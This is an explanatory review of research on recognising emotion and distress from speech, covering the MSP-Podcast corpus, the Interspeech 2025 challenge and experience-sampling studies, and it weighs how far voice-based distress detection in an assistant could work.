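*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes MSP-Podcast, the largest collection of natural emotional speech in English, after ten years of work on it. The collection has 267,905 clips, each 2.75 to 11 seconds long, from 6,007 podcasts. At least five people rate every clip. Each rater picks one main emotion from anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt, neutral and "other", then ticks any further emotions they notice from a longer list that includes frustration, concern and depression. Raters also score valence, arousal and dominance (how weak or strong the speaker sounds) from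 1 to 7.

The emotion with the most votes becomes the clip's category label, and the average ratings become its labels for valence, arousal and dominance. No emotion won the vote for 48,180 clips, or 18% of the collection. Researchers usually leave these clips out of their tests, and many also leave them out of training, even though an assistant can't skip users whose voices are ambiguous.

Listeners' agreement on the main emotion, measured by kappa, is 0.41 across the collection, which Busso and colleagues consider high for natural speech with eight categories. In 2021 they noticed that some online workers, probably bots, were giving random answers, such as "happy" for every clip in a batch. To make the ratings more reliable, they removed 430 workers with 44,968 annotations and hired students who had passed a screening test. Students who often disagreed with the others got extra training,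 in which they rated disputed clips again and then saw the others' answers.

This procedure removes careless answers, but it may also teach students to answer like one another. Some of their agreement could then reflect that training rather than anything an untrained listener, or a user's friend, would notice in the voice.

### Why acted speech gives higher scores

For years, researchers tested classifiers mostly on actors' speech. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 35 collections of emotional speech and records whether each one's labels give the emotion the speaker intended or the one listeners perceived. Three of the best-known acted collections differ from MSP-Podcast in almost every respect.

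| Collection | Speakers | Clips | Emotion categories | Speech | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 24 | 1,440 | 8 | Actors, fixed script | Intended |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 7,442 | 6 | Actors, fixed script | Intended and perceived |
| IEMOCAP | 10 | 10,039 | 10, often cut to 4 | Actors, scripted and improvised dialogue | Intended and perceived |
| MSP-Podcast | 3,641 | 267,905 | 8, plus "other" | Podcasts | Perceived |

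In RAVDESS, actors repeat the same few sentences with different emotions, so most of the variation a classifier detects in one actor's voice comes from the emotion. A podcast speaker's voice also varies with the topic, the microphone and the person they are talking to. Busso and colleagues add that acted expressions are often exaggerated or stereotypical.

Researchers' choices can make the task even easier. IEMOCAP consists of 151 recorded conversations between pairs of actors, according to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), and its ten categories include frustration and fear. The version that Zhang and colleagues describe as commonly adopted keeps only four emotions and 5,531 clips, discarding 45% of the material. With only ten speakers, results also depend on how researchers divide the recordings between training and testing. *Revisiting Modeling and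 Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites an estimate that 81% of papers using IEMOCAP have irreproducible results, and says many papers do not explain how they split the data.

A classifier's high scores on some speech collections can transfer badly to others. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) tested a published classifier, emotion2vec+ large, without further training. It reached an average macro-F1 of 0.667 across 21 collections of acted and natural speech, but only 0.235 on MSP-Podcast. Its developers had trained it on 17 of the 21 collections, and on the other four it no longer outperformed the paper's own model. The number of categories also varies between collections, so acting does not explain the whole drop. Much of the drop probably comes from the classifier's familiarity with the recordings, an advantage it will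 rarely have in a voice assistant.

Training only on podcasts can also hurt performance on other kinds of speech. When Bellver-Soler and colleagues removed two acted collections from their model's training data, its average score on unfamiliar collections, most of which are acted, fell from 0.440 to 0.362. Developers therefore need training recordings that resemble the intended use, and podcast speakers addressing an audience only partly resemble someone asking a device about the weather.

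### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

Researchers can best compare classifiers when every team uses the same clips and none can see the answers. The speech technology conference Interspeech hosted such a contest in 2025, with more than 324 hours of recordings from MSP-Podcast. The organisers, Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), report in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* that 93 research teams took part. One task was to choose among the eight emotions, and the other was to predict valence, arousal and dominance.

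The test set had 3,200 clips, 400 for each emotion, and the organisers kept the labels secret. It left out clips on which the raters had failed to agree. The training data were much less balanced, with 29,243 neutral clips and only 1,120 for fear, so teams had to stop their software from favouring common emotions.

*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won the emotion task. It combines 14 classifiers, most of which use both sound and an automatic transcript. Its macro-F1 was 0.4316 and its accuracy was 43.19%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Simpler systems came close. Feng and colleagues combined three classifiers to reach a macro-F1 above 0.41, which beat 95% of submissions, and a single classifier that used only sound scored above 0.37, about 0.06 below the winner.

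Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues won the other task by averaging the predictions of two systems (*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*). The scores are concordance correlations with the average listener rating.

| Scale | Organisers' baseline | Winning system |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| Valence | 0.623 | 0.642 |
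| Dominance | 0.478 | 0.498 |
| Average | 0.580 | 0.608 |

For valence, which matters most for distress, a score of 0.642 means the software's estimates broadly follow the listeners' ratings but often fail to match them on individual clips.

Transcripts helped in both tasks. In Feng and colleagues' tests on the development clips, adding text raised macro-F1 from 0.383 to 0.402 with one encoder and from 0.376 to 0.389 with another. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found the largest gain in valence, from 0.700 to 0.733, and a smaller gain in arousal, from 0.653 to 0.669. This makes sense because words such as "funeral" and "holiday" are strong clues to whether a topic is pleasant, while loudness and speed are already good clues to arousal. But text helps only when the words agree with the listeners' judgement. If a distressed user says "I'm fine", the transcript would make the estimate less accurate.

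The balanced test set fairly tests whether software can recognise rare emotions, but it doesn't represent everyday speech, which is mostly neutral. Even the full MSP-Podcast collection isn't typical, because Busso and colleagues used emotion software to pick expressive clips from millions of candidates. For comparison, they also built a test set from 117 podcasts without this selection. Their WavLM baseline scored a macro-F1 of 0.356 on the balanced clips and 0.206 on the unselected ones. Human raters also agreed less on the unselected clips, with a kappa of 0.29 against 0.51.

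The baseline labelled 28% of the unselected clips correctly. Of the clips with one of the eight labels, 58% are neutral, so a program that labelled every clip "neutral" would be right about twice as often, although its macro-F1 would be only 0.09. Software that does well when every emotion is equally common may often detect emotion in ordinary speech that listeners consider neutral. In an assistant, many of those errors would be false alarms.

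### Classifiers against audio language models

A developer might ask an audio language model how the user sounds instead of using a specialised classifier. Bellver-Soler and colleagues compared the two approaches on 3,113 clips from MSP-Podcast's development set. Their own system, the Audio System One Model (ASOM), falls between the two. A Whisper encoder turns the clip into a vector, and a text model does the same for each possible answer, such as a short description of sadness. A small trained network scores how well each answer fits the sound. Developers can write new questions without retraining the system, and it answers 20 of them in about 13 milliseconds.

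| System | Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ASOM | Sound | 0.383 |
| ASOM, earlier version | Sound and transcript | 0.402 |
| DeepSER, a building block of MEDUSA | Sound and transcript | 0.400 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, trained on podcast labels | Sound | 0.357 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untuned | Sound | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untuned | Transcript only | 0.261 |

The advantage of the two systems with transcripts is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Both of their scores fall within the 95% interval for ASOM with sound alone, which is 0.353 to 0.412. Bellver-Soler and colleagues also used the development set to choose between versions of their model, which may have raised its score slightly.

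Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was the best of six audio language models tested without extra training on emotion labels. With only the transcript, it kept 84% of its score, and adding the sound raised the score by only 0.05. Voice and words often point to the same emotion, and either might have been enough, so the 84% doesn't measure how many of its answers depended on the words.

Recordings whose words give no clue to the emotion provide a cleaner test. On 17 unfamiliar collections of this kind, ASOM averaged 0.419 and the best untuned audio language model averaged 0.281. On the four unfamiliar collections where the words revealed the emotion, the best audio language model led ASOM by 0.550 to 0.494. The untuned models were therefore weakest when the words did not reveal the emotion, which is the case a voice-based distress detector is meant to handle.

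Further training on 169,000 podcast clips labeled for emotion raised the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's score from 0.256 to 0.357, so its low starting score was partly due to how it had learned to use the sound. All six models are openly available and have roughly 5 to 9 billion parameters. The large commercial models behind leading assistants may do better, but these scores don't measure how those assistants respond to tone during a conversation.

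### When a probability is worse than a constant guess

A distress alarm needs a threshold, so the probability behind a label matters as much as the label. Bellver-Soler and colleagues scored the probabilities by log loss, which compares them with the listeners' votes on each clip:

log loss = −sum over emotions of (share of votes × natural logarithm of predicted probability)

A lower log loss is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. If three listeners choose sadness and two choose neutral, software that gives sadness 60% and neutral 35% has a log loss of 0.73. Software that gives sadness 97% and neutral 1% has a log loss of 1.86. Both output "sadness", so they would score the same on a measure such as macro-F1, but the second gives only 1% to an answer that two of the five listeners chose.

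On the podcast clips, ASOM had a log loss of 1.507. A constant guess that always gave each emotion its overall share of the votes scored 1.863. Every untuned audio language model scored 2.097 or more, which is worse than even a guess of one eighth for each emotion, which would score 2.079. These models picked the right label more often than a constant guess would, but they were far too confident when they were wrong.

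Overconfidence makes a threshold hard to set. If a classifier is well calibrated, clips that it gives a 70% probability of sadness get about 70% of their votes for sadness from listeners, and a developer can roughly predict what a 70% threshold will do. An overconfident classifier gives mostly probabilities near 0% or 100%. Moving the threshold from 70% to 90% might barely change which users trigger the alarm, and predictions made with 97% confidence could be right only half the time.

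An alarm needs the model to rank distressed users above others, and a model with a poor log loss can still do this because overconfident scores can be in the right order. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested models with yes-or-no questions about eight emotion words that were not used as labels in ASOM's training. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a clip with the emotion scores higher than a clip without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best untuned audio language model reached 0.720 and ASOM 0.714, so the two ranked clips about equally well.

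A developer with enough labelled recordings could therefore check how often the model is right when it gives a probability of 97%, and use the result to choose the threshold. Training on listeners' votes also helps. The retrained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had a log loss of 1.485, slightly better than ASOM's. But the developer would have to repeat the check after rewording the question. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio, another open model, five versions of the same emotion question, its best and worst macro-F1 differed by more than 20 percentage points on 11 of 35 collections.

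Calibration also depends on the mix of recordings. Software calibrated on podcast clips that researchers chose for their emotional content will probably overestimate emotion in routine requests to an assistant. Even a well-calibrated score of 70% for sadness only predicts how raters would vote, which may differ from how the speaker feels.

### Is the software wrong, or are the labels?

When a classifier labels a clip as sad and the official label is neutral, it may have misclassified the voice, or its answer may match what two of five listeners heard. The acted Italian clips that Giordano and colleagues studied help to distinguish these cases, because each clip has both an intended emotion and votes from five listeners.

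In 66.4% of cases, individual listeners picked the emotion the actor had been told to express. The most common answer among five listeners was correct for 79.1% of clips, because voting cancelled out many individual mistakes. The best classifier that Giordano and colleagues trained on these intended emotions correctly identified an average of 82.5% of each emotion's clips in the test set. It did better than a typical listener but, unlike the listeners, it had trained on thousands of labelled clips from the same collection.

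When trained to predict the listeners' most popular answer instead, the best classifier scored 74.6%. Nearly all of its errors were on clips that split the listeners. It was right on 92% of the unanimous clips but only 48% of the ties. A fixed rule decides which of the two tied emotions counts as correct, so software that always named one of them would be right only about half the time. The classifier's errors on ties are therefore weak evidence of how well it can interpret a voice.

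In natural speech, emotions are harder to classify when listeners disagree about them, but a classifier can do poorly even when listeners mostly agree. Omidi and Hansen (2026), in *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, grouped MSP-Podcast clips by how widely the raters' choices were spread and tested a classifier with nine categories, including "other". With ordinary single labels, macro-F1 was 0.327 on the clips with the least disagreement, 0.243 in the middle group and 0.145 on the most disputed clips. The classifier used a smaller encoder than the contest winners, and macro-F1 counts rare emotions as much as common ones, so 0.327 isn't an upper limit for current software.

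The contest's balanced test set allows a rough comparison with people. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If eight answers are equally common, two raters would agree by chance on 12.5% of clips. The reported kappa of 0.51 then implies that they choose the same emotion for about 57%. The winning software matched the raters' most popular answer for 43%. Matching a group's most popular answer is generally easier than matching one other person, so a typical rater would probably outperform the software by more than these figures suggest. Disagreement between raters limits the achievable accuracy to well below 100%, but the software hasn't reached that limit.

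Keeping all the raters' votes during training seems to improve a classifier's probabilities more reliably than its labels. In Omidi and Hansen's study, training on the votes, with a small weight for the additional emotions raters ticked, reduced the distance between predictions and votes from 0.322 to 0.189 (0 means identical). Macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.287 to 0.292. Giordano and colleagues also found probabilities closer to the votes and about the same labels. In *MEDUSA*, by contrast, replacing the votes with single labels reduced macro-F1 by an average of 8%, more than any other change the team tried. For an alarm, better probabilities are valuable in themselves because they let a developer treat a divided vote differently from a unanimous one.

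### From eight emotions to a yes or no

A distress detector only has to decide whether a speaker is distressed, so a low score on identifying eight emotions doesn't by itself show that it would fail. If a classifier always recognised that a clip expressed either fear or sadness but guessed which, it would label half of these clips wrongly, yet an alarm that responds to either emotion would catch every one. Mistakes like this are common. In the Italian collection, listeners most often disagreed with the actors' instructions over fear and sadness, and the classifiers tended to confuse the same pairs of emotions that people did.

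A classifier that chose only between distressed and not distressed, rather than among eight categories, would still make some mistakes. Confusing a sad voice with a neutral one would matter just as much, and a flat "No, I'm fine" is close to the boundary between them. The developer would also have to decide which emotions count as distress. An angry caller may need support or may only want a refund, and a crying caller may be relieved.

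On the emotions it had trained on, ASOM's yes-or-no judgments had an AUC of 0.762, which hints at what to expect from a distress detector. If the scores of clips with and without an emotion follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that makes the two error rates equal would give a sensitivity and a specificity of about 69% each. These figures are averages across separate emotions as podcast listeners perceived them. Pooling several unpleasant emotions might improve accuracy, while having to find distress in short, guarded answers might reduce it.

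## How well does everyday speech predict what speakers say they feel?

Tone of voice alone is a very weak predictor of what speakers report feeling. In two large studies from 2026, predictions from prosody correlated with people's ratings of their current state at 0.15 or less, where 1 would be a perfect match. Predictions from words reached 0.36, but the study that found this had asked people to talk about their feelings.

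### Recording the voice and the feeling together

Psychologists use experience sampling to find out what people feel during an ordinary day. A phone prompts each participant several times a day to answer a few questions about how they feel at that moment. In studies of speech, the participant then makes a short recording. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) explains that this method reduces memory errors and captures people in their normal routine. The speaker's own rating replaces listeners' votes as the label the software has to predict.

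Researchers also have to stop the software from recognising people instead of feelings. Suppose Anna, who is nearly always cheerful, makes 20 recordings, with 15 in the training data and five in the test data. The software can learn what Anna sounds like and guess "cheerful" for the last five without detecting any emotion. To prevent this, researchers put all of a person's recordings in either the training data or the test data. The test then resembles an assistant's first conversation with a new user.

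The usual score in these studies is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the ratings. When there are no ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of recordings. If three people rate their contentment 1, 2 and 3 and the software swaps the last two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.5. A random order gives about 0.

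### When everyone reads the same sentences

In *Collecting Prosody in the Wild*, Koch, Bemmann and colleagues (2026) isolated tone by choosing the words participants spoke. Adults across Germany rated how pleasant and how activated they felt on six-point scales at the end of the day. They then read aloud three positive sentences, such as "My team won yesterday", three neutral ones and three negative ones, such as "Nobody is interested in my life". The phone calculated 88 measures of pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality, then deleted the audio. After removing recordings without clear speech, the researchers had 9,877 recordings from 560 people.

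For people the software had not heard before, its predictions correlated at 0.12 with arousal and 0.02 with valence (how good or bad the person felt). A much larger set of 6,373 measures gave 0.13 and 0.03. Bad recordings can't fully explain these results, because software using the same measures identified the speaker's sex with about 92% accuracy. The measures contained almost no information about valence, which matters most for detecting distress.

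The result probably underestimates what tone reveals in conversation. Someone reading "The plate is on the round table" from a screen has little reason to express a feeling. Participants could also skip the recording if they were somewhere noisy or couldn't talk, and they skipped about a third of the prompts. If people skipped more often when they were upset, the study would have missed some of the most useful recordings. Because the phones deleted the audio, nobody could check whether participants had read the sentences as written.

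### When people describe their day

Another team led by Timo Koch let people choose their own words in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026). The participants were psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin, whose phones prompted them three times a day for three weeks. The students rated how content and how sad they felt from 0 to 3, and their energy level, which served as the measure of arousal, from 0 to 4. They then recorded a description of their situation, thoughts and feelings. The final data set had 12,285 recordings, averaging 25 seconds of speech, from 934 students.

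The researchers trained separate models on different kinds of information. The table gives the median rank correlations for students who were not in the training data.

| Information given to the model | Contentment | Sadness | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 prosodic measures | 0.15 | Could not be computed | 0.11 |
| Speech encoder's output | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Counts of different types of word | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
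| Text encoder's output | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| All of the above | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

For sadness, the prosody model gave nearly every recording the same score, so the recordings could not be ranked by score. The model may have had little sadness to learn from, since the students' average was only 0.49 out of 3.

The transcript alone did almost as well as everything combined. When the researchers hid common emotion words, the text model's correlations fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the model was using more than statements such as "I am happy". For example, students who talked about being tired or ill tended to report less energy.

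The speech encoder's results are harder to interpret. It received only sound and did much better than the 88 prosodic measures, so it may have detected aspects of tone that they miss. But speech encoders also pick up some of the words, and Koch and colleagues think this probably explains why it performed about as well as the text encoder. Running it on the German read-aloud sentences would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the phones had deleted the audio. Both encoders are several years old, and newer ones may extract more from the same recordings.

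The students' instructions favoured predictions based on words, because people who have just been asked about their thoughts and feelings usually mention them. Someone asking an assistant for a weather forecast has little reason to do so. The researchers also discarded recordings with fewer than ten words or less than five seconds of speech, so a reply as short as "No, I'm fine" would have been excluded. The models' errors generally shrank as recordings got longer, up to about 30 seconds, but most requests to an assistant would be much shorter than that.

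Some of the correlation may also come from differences between people. A model that could tell generally contented students from generally discontented ones would score above zero even if it couldn't detect changes in anyone's mood. Koch and colleagues point out that their test measures how well the models work on new people, not how well they track changes in one person's mood.

Earlier studies had also found little information in tone. Weidman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *(Not) Hearing Happiness*, tried to predict changes in happy mood from the sound of everyday recordings. Three types of machine learning did barely better than chance. Human coders did no better than the models, which suggests that the recordings contained few audible clues. *Semantic content outperforms speech prosody in predicting affective experience in naturalistic settings*, an earlier preprint from Koch's group,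 reported correlations of 0.17 for prosody and 0.33 for words across 25,403 recordings.

### From listeners' labels to speakers' own

Unlike the models in these studies, which learned from speakers' own ratings, most commercial and academic emotion software learns from listeners' ratings. El-Tawil and colleagues measured how much worse such software does when tested against speakers' ratings. They trained models on podcast clips from MSP-Podcast and tested them on MuSE, a collection of 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. Speakers had rated their own valence and arousal just after talking. The scores are concordance correlations.

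| Prediction | Scored against listeners | Scored against speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal, from sound | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from sound | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Valence, from transcripts (two models) | 0.62 and 0.64 | 0.32 and 0.31 |

The software's arousal estimates here were almost unrelated to how activated speakers said they were, even though arousal is usually easier to predict from sound than valence. Valence estimates did better, scoring around 0.3, but the transcript models' scores fell by about half.

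The two columns are not perfectly comparable because listeners rated segments of about 12 seconds, while speakers rated the whole monologue. A speaker might sound agitated for one sentence and calm for the rest. But when the researchers averaged the sound model's predictions over each monologue, the arousal score was still about zero (−0.04).

Like the software, the listeners had trouble judging what the speakers said they felt. Their ratings of the segments agreed with the speakers' own ratings at −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence, so software that imitated the listeners better would not have helped.

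The models did better on IEMOCAP, the collection of acted conversations, where the sound model scored 0.53 for arousal and 0.42 for valence against the actors' own ratings. But the actors rated themselves after watching their recordings, so they had heard the same voice as the listeners. When El-Tawil and colleagues trained the sound model further on the actors' ratings, its valence score on the unscripted monologues fell from 0.26 to 0.04. Training on additional self-reports doesn't help much if they come from a very different situation.

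### When the subject matters to the speaker

El-Tawil and colleagues also found that a language model predicted valence well when a passage was personally significant to its speaker. They asked gpt-oss-20B, an openly available model, to rate each passage's significance from 1 to 5. For instance, a real event in the speaker's own life would rate higher than a hypothetical one. The same model then predicted the speaker's valence from the transcript. On MuSE, its predictions scored 0.8 for the most significant passages, 0.49 for the next level down, and around zero for the two lowest levels. On IEMOCAP, they scored 0.7 and 0.65 for the top two levels.

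This makes sense if people express themselves more openly when a subject matters to them. The words someone uses to describe a parent's death are likely to match how they feel, but a person talking about a parking space may feel terrible for reasons they never mention.

However, a language model rated how significant each passage was, and nobody asked the speakers what was significant to them. The researchers checked a random tenth of the ratings for obvious errors and recommend that experts provide the ratings in future. The model may have given high ratings to passages whose emotion was easy to read, which would make success on those passages less surprising. El-Tawil and colleagues report almost no correlation between significance and valence (0.01 on MuSE), but this doesn't rule out that explanation. The correlation could be near zero even if the model rated both very happy and very unhappy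 passages as significant, and passages at those extremes are easier to tell apart than passages in the middle.

The improvement is also weak evidence that tone reveals what speakers feel, because models that used transcripts consistently beat the sound model at each level of significance. An assistant could probably guess how a user describing a painful breakup feels, but it would be relying on the user's words. If the user says only "No, I'm fine," the assistant has almost no significant content to analyze.

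### Everyday stress

Stress might be easier to hear than sadness or discontent, because it can tense the muscles and speed up breathing. In *Vocal-Stress Diary* (2022), 111 working adults in Germany sent voice messages for a week and reported the stressors they faced at work each day. On days with more stressors, they spoke faster and with more intensity.

They did so regardless of how stressed they said they felt, according to HuffPost UK. Their voices may have revealed strain they had not noticed, but a person with a packed day may simply talk faster because there is more to get through. Javed (2022) reported in *A stressful work environment could change your voice, study finds* that the researchers said the voice would be neither the only nor the best indicator of stress.

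Topalian, Elbeji and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Signatures of Momentary Psychological Stress in Real-Life Environments*, looked for signs of stress in a much larger group, 4,155 participants in the international Colive Voice project. At home, participants rated their stress from 1 to 5, read out a passage from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and held an "aaah" for as long as they could. The researchers split participants into four groups by sex and language (French or English), analysed each group separately, and allowed for age, smoking, fatigue, depression and several other influences.

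Vocal features were associated with stress in every group except French-speaking men, but the features differed by group. Among English-speaking women, two of 92 features in the reading task were associated with stress, both of them technical measures of articulation. Stressed French-speaking women had shorter pauses and less steady loudness. Neither group of men showed any link in the reading task, though stressed English-speaking men held the "aaah" at a lower pitch. No feature was linked to stress across genders, languages or tasks, so these results give no reason to expect a detector based on French-speaking women's pauses to work for anyone else.

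The lower pitch is also the opposite of what most laboratory studies find. One possible reason is that people reported whether they felt tense, restless, nervous, anxious or unable to sleep "these days", a longer period than the few minutes of a stressful experiment. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* (Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 studies of healthy adults, also describes the search for reliable acoustic markers as inconsistent.

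Even a real change in the voice may have more than one meaning. The German workers spoke with more intensity on stressful days. In Carlier and colleagues' study of Dutch-speaking volunteers in Belgium, people spoke more loudly and with shorter pauses when they felt good. If an assistant detects that a user is speaking louder than usual, the user could be having a bad day at work or be in a good mood.

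An experiment by Kappen, Vanhollebeke and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress*, may help to explain the inconsistency. Each participant did two unpleasant tasks on different days. One was a virtual ball game in which the other players left them out. The other combined difficult mental arithmetic with unfavourable comparisons to other people. Participants described a picture aloud after each task and after a neutral version of it.

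Both tasks made people feel worse, but only the arithmetic increased their sweat gland activity and made them say they were stressed. It was also the only task that clearly changed their voices, raising their pitch and making them speak faster. If this holds outside the laboratory, a user who feels rejected but whose body is not on alert may sound much the same as usual.

The experiment provides stronger evidence for a change in the voice than for the lack of one. In the ball game, the estimated rise in pitch was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.50, so a moderate effect is still possible. The study suggests why one stressed person might sound different while another does not. Stress that puts the body on alert seems to be easier to hear than low mood, and distress can take either form.

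### Why a real association can be a poor prediction

Studies such as Colive Voice test whether stressed people sound different on average, but an assistant has to decide whether one person is stressed, which is much harder.

Suppose researchers record 1,000 stressed women and 1,000 calm women. The stressed women have an average pitch of 205 Hz and the calm women 200 Hz, and individual women in both groups typically differ from their group's average by about 20 Hz. With this many women, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a million studies, so the researchers can be confident that stress and pitch are related.

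Suppose a woman speaks to an assistant at 204 Hz. The best available rule calls everyone above 202.5 Hz stressed and everyone below it calm. If pitch follows a bell curve in each group, that rule is right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Recording another million women would give a more precise estimate of the 5 Hz difference but would not make the rule more accurate, because the two groups would still overlap almost completely.

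In *Voice as objective biomarker of stress*, Menne, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) found that speech features were associated with the stress hormone cortisol and with anger. But when they tried to identify which participants had gone through a stressful task, their models reached an area under the curve of only 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The same reasoning applies to the correlations from experience sampling. If the software makes the best possible use of a correlation r, then:

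typical error = spread of people's ratings × √(1 − r²)

The students' contentment ratings had a standard deviation of 0.86 points, which would be the typical error of a program that ignored the recordings and always guessed the average. If we treat the rank correlation of 0.37 as a Pearson correlation, using the recordings reduces that error by 7%, to about 0.80 points. The same calculation gives a reduction of 3% for sadness, where the correlation was 0.24, and less than 1% for arousal in the read-aloud study, where it was 0.12.

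Such correlations can still help researchers. With thousands of recordings, individual errors largely cancel out, and a psychologist could learn whether students' mood tends to dip before exams. An assistant can't average over thousands of people when it decides how to answer one of them, so an alarm based on a correlation of 0.24 would make many mistakes.

### Does it help to know a speaker's usual voice?

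Friends notice when someone sounds unlike herself because they know how she normally sounds. An assistant that has talked to the same user for months could similarly compare the user's voice with how it usually sounds.

In the read-aloud study, Koch and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in four prosodic measures came from lasting differences between speakers.

| Measure | Share of variation that lies between speakers |
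|---|---|
| Clarity of the tone compared with breath and noise | 69% |
| Loudness | 67% |
| Range of pitch | 35% |
| Rate of voiced segments, a rough measure of speed | 33% |

Without earlier recordings of a speaker, software can't distinguish someone who is subdued from someone who always talks quietly. Some differences in loudness between participants may not come from their voices, because they used their own phones and some may have held them closer than others. Comparing each recording with a personal baseline would remove either kind of difference, as long as that difference stayed constant.

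A rough calculation shows how much a baseline could help. Suppose that a person's mood varies from day to day but that everyone has the same average mood. Comparing each recording with the speaker's own average then raises the correlation between a vocal measure and mood:

correlation with baseline = correlation without baseline / √(1 − share of variation between speakers)

If loudness correlated with mood at 0.12, comparing each speaker only with themselves would raise the correlation to 0.21. Some of the remaining variation in a speaker's loudness would come from background noise, tiredness and distance from the phone.

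The results from Carlier and colleagues are in the same range. They prompted volunteers ten times a day for two weeks, obtained 1,015 recordings from 51 of them, and compared each recording with that person's average. No single vocal measure correlated with any emotion above 0.23, and none was reliably linked to anger or anxiety. The researchers then let their models use different weights for each participant and tested the models on new recordings from the same people. Voice accounted for at most 5% of the variation in any emotion, and words for at most 10%. On average, participants made a recording after only 19% of the surveys they completed.

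Li, Maddala and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, also found most links between voice and mood by comparing each student with themselves. They found no reliable link with arousal, although it is the scale that listeners and software usually judge best.

Tests of personalised emotion software are encouraging, but they measure how well it predicts the emotion labelled in a recording. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025) describes a system that animates the faces of digital characters from speech. The system's emotion classifier became more accurate when it was given a neutral sample of the speaker's voice, and improved further after brief retraining on one to three labelled samples of each emotion from that speaker. The developers did not test whether it also got better at predicting what speakers felt.

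Other studies have personalised predictions of what people feel from data other than their voices. In *Measuring affective state*, Berkemeier, Kamphuis and colleagues followed 16 doctoral candidates in the Netherlands for about nine months with sensor rings and phone data. Models trained on one person's data predicted that person's ratings better than models trained on everyone else's. The correlations averaged 0.28 for valence (0.14 to 0.60 across individuals) and 0.36 for arousal (0.16 to 0.69). Personal models may therefore work well for some people and badly for others, and a developer would need to collect ratings from each user to find out which.

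A personal model also has to predict better than a simple guess that people feel the way they usually do. In *Smartphone-Tracked Digital Markers of Momentary Subjective Stress in College Students* (2023), which used students' phone app use to predict stress, personal models beat that guess but general models mostly did not. The question remains open for voice. *Voice analysis as an objective state marker in bipolar disorder* (2016) used recordings of patients' phone calls and could not establish whether personal models were better than general ones.

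Comparing a user's voice with a personal baseline has another weakness that more data would not fix. The comparison detects changes, so it depends on the user having been all right when the assistant learned the baseline. If a man starts using an assistant after months of feeling hopeless, his flat voice becomes the baseline, and the assistant might detect a change only when he recovers.

### Could the speakers be wrong?

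All of these studies treat speakers' ratings as correct, but people can misjudge or misreport their own feelings. Carlier and colleagues note that the frequent prompts in experience sampling are a burden, so people may answer carelessly. They add that thinking about emotions many times a day may change them, and that some participants give answers that make them look good. Berkemeier and colleagues also point out that people are not always fully aware of how they feel. Inaccurate ratings would make the software seem less accurate than it is.

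The questions can also measure something other than what was intended. The Texas students rated their "energy level", and those who reported more energy also tended to be more content. Koch and colleagues suspect that the question measured vitality more than arousal in the strict sense. A frightened student with a racing heart might well report low energy. A listener would probably rate the same student's voice as high in arousal, and both ratings could be correct.

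Random errors in the ratings lower the correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = correlation with the true feeling × √(reliability of the ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in feeling. If it were only 0.5, so that half the variation was noise, the read-aloud study's correlation of 0.12 for arousal would correspond to a true correlation of 0.17, and its 0.02 for valence to 0.03. Both would still be weak. Noise also can't explain why words did so much better than prosody in the Texas study, because the researchers scored both against the same ratings.

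Systematic errors in self-reports raise a more serious objection. A student who doesn't want to admit to sadness may choose 0 on the scale and also avoid mentioning it in the recording. Software that analyzed the words would then be marked correct for predicting the rating. If the student's voice still sounded sad, software that detected the sadness would be marked wrong. Studies based on self-report could therefore underestimate how useful tone is when users say they are fine but are not, which is where people hope it will help most.

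The voice may well contain information that self-reports miss. Showing this requires evidence that depends on neither self-reports nor the voice, and the stress studies offer some. The German workers' voices changed with the number of stressors in their day even when their reported stress did not. In the experiment by Kappen and colleagues, the voice changed in the task that also affected the sweat glands.

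But that information seems to concern how hard the body is working, which is different from suffering. The workers still had to report their own stressors, and a demanding day can be a satisfying one. The people left out of the ball game said they felt worse, but their voices gave no clear sign of it. A better test would follow people whose voices and self-reports disagree and see which predicts who later needs help.

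## Can the voice reveal severe distress or suicide risk?

Software can recognise some severely distressed callers to crisis lines by their voices, but it does better with their words. The crisis-line studies haven't shown that it can find people who hide suicidal thoughts.

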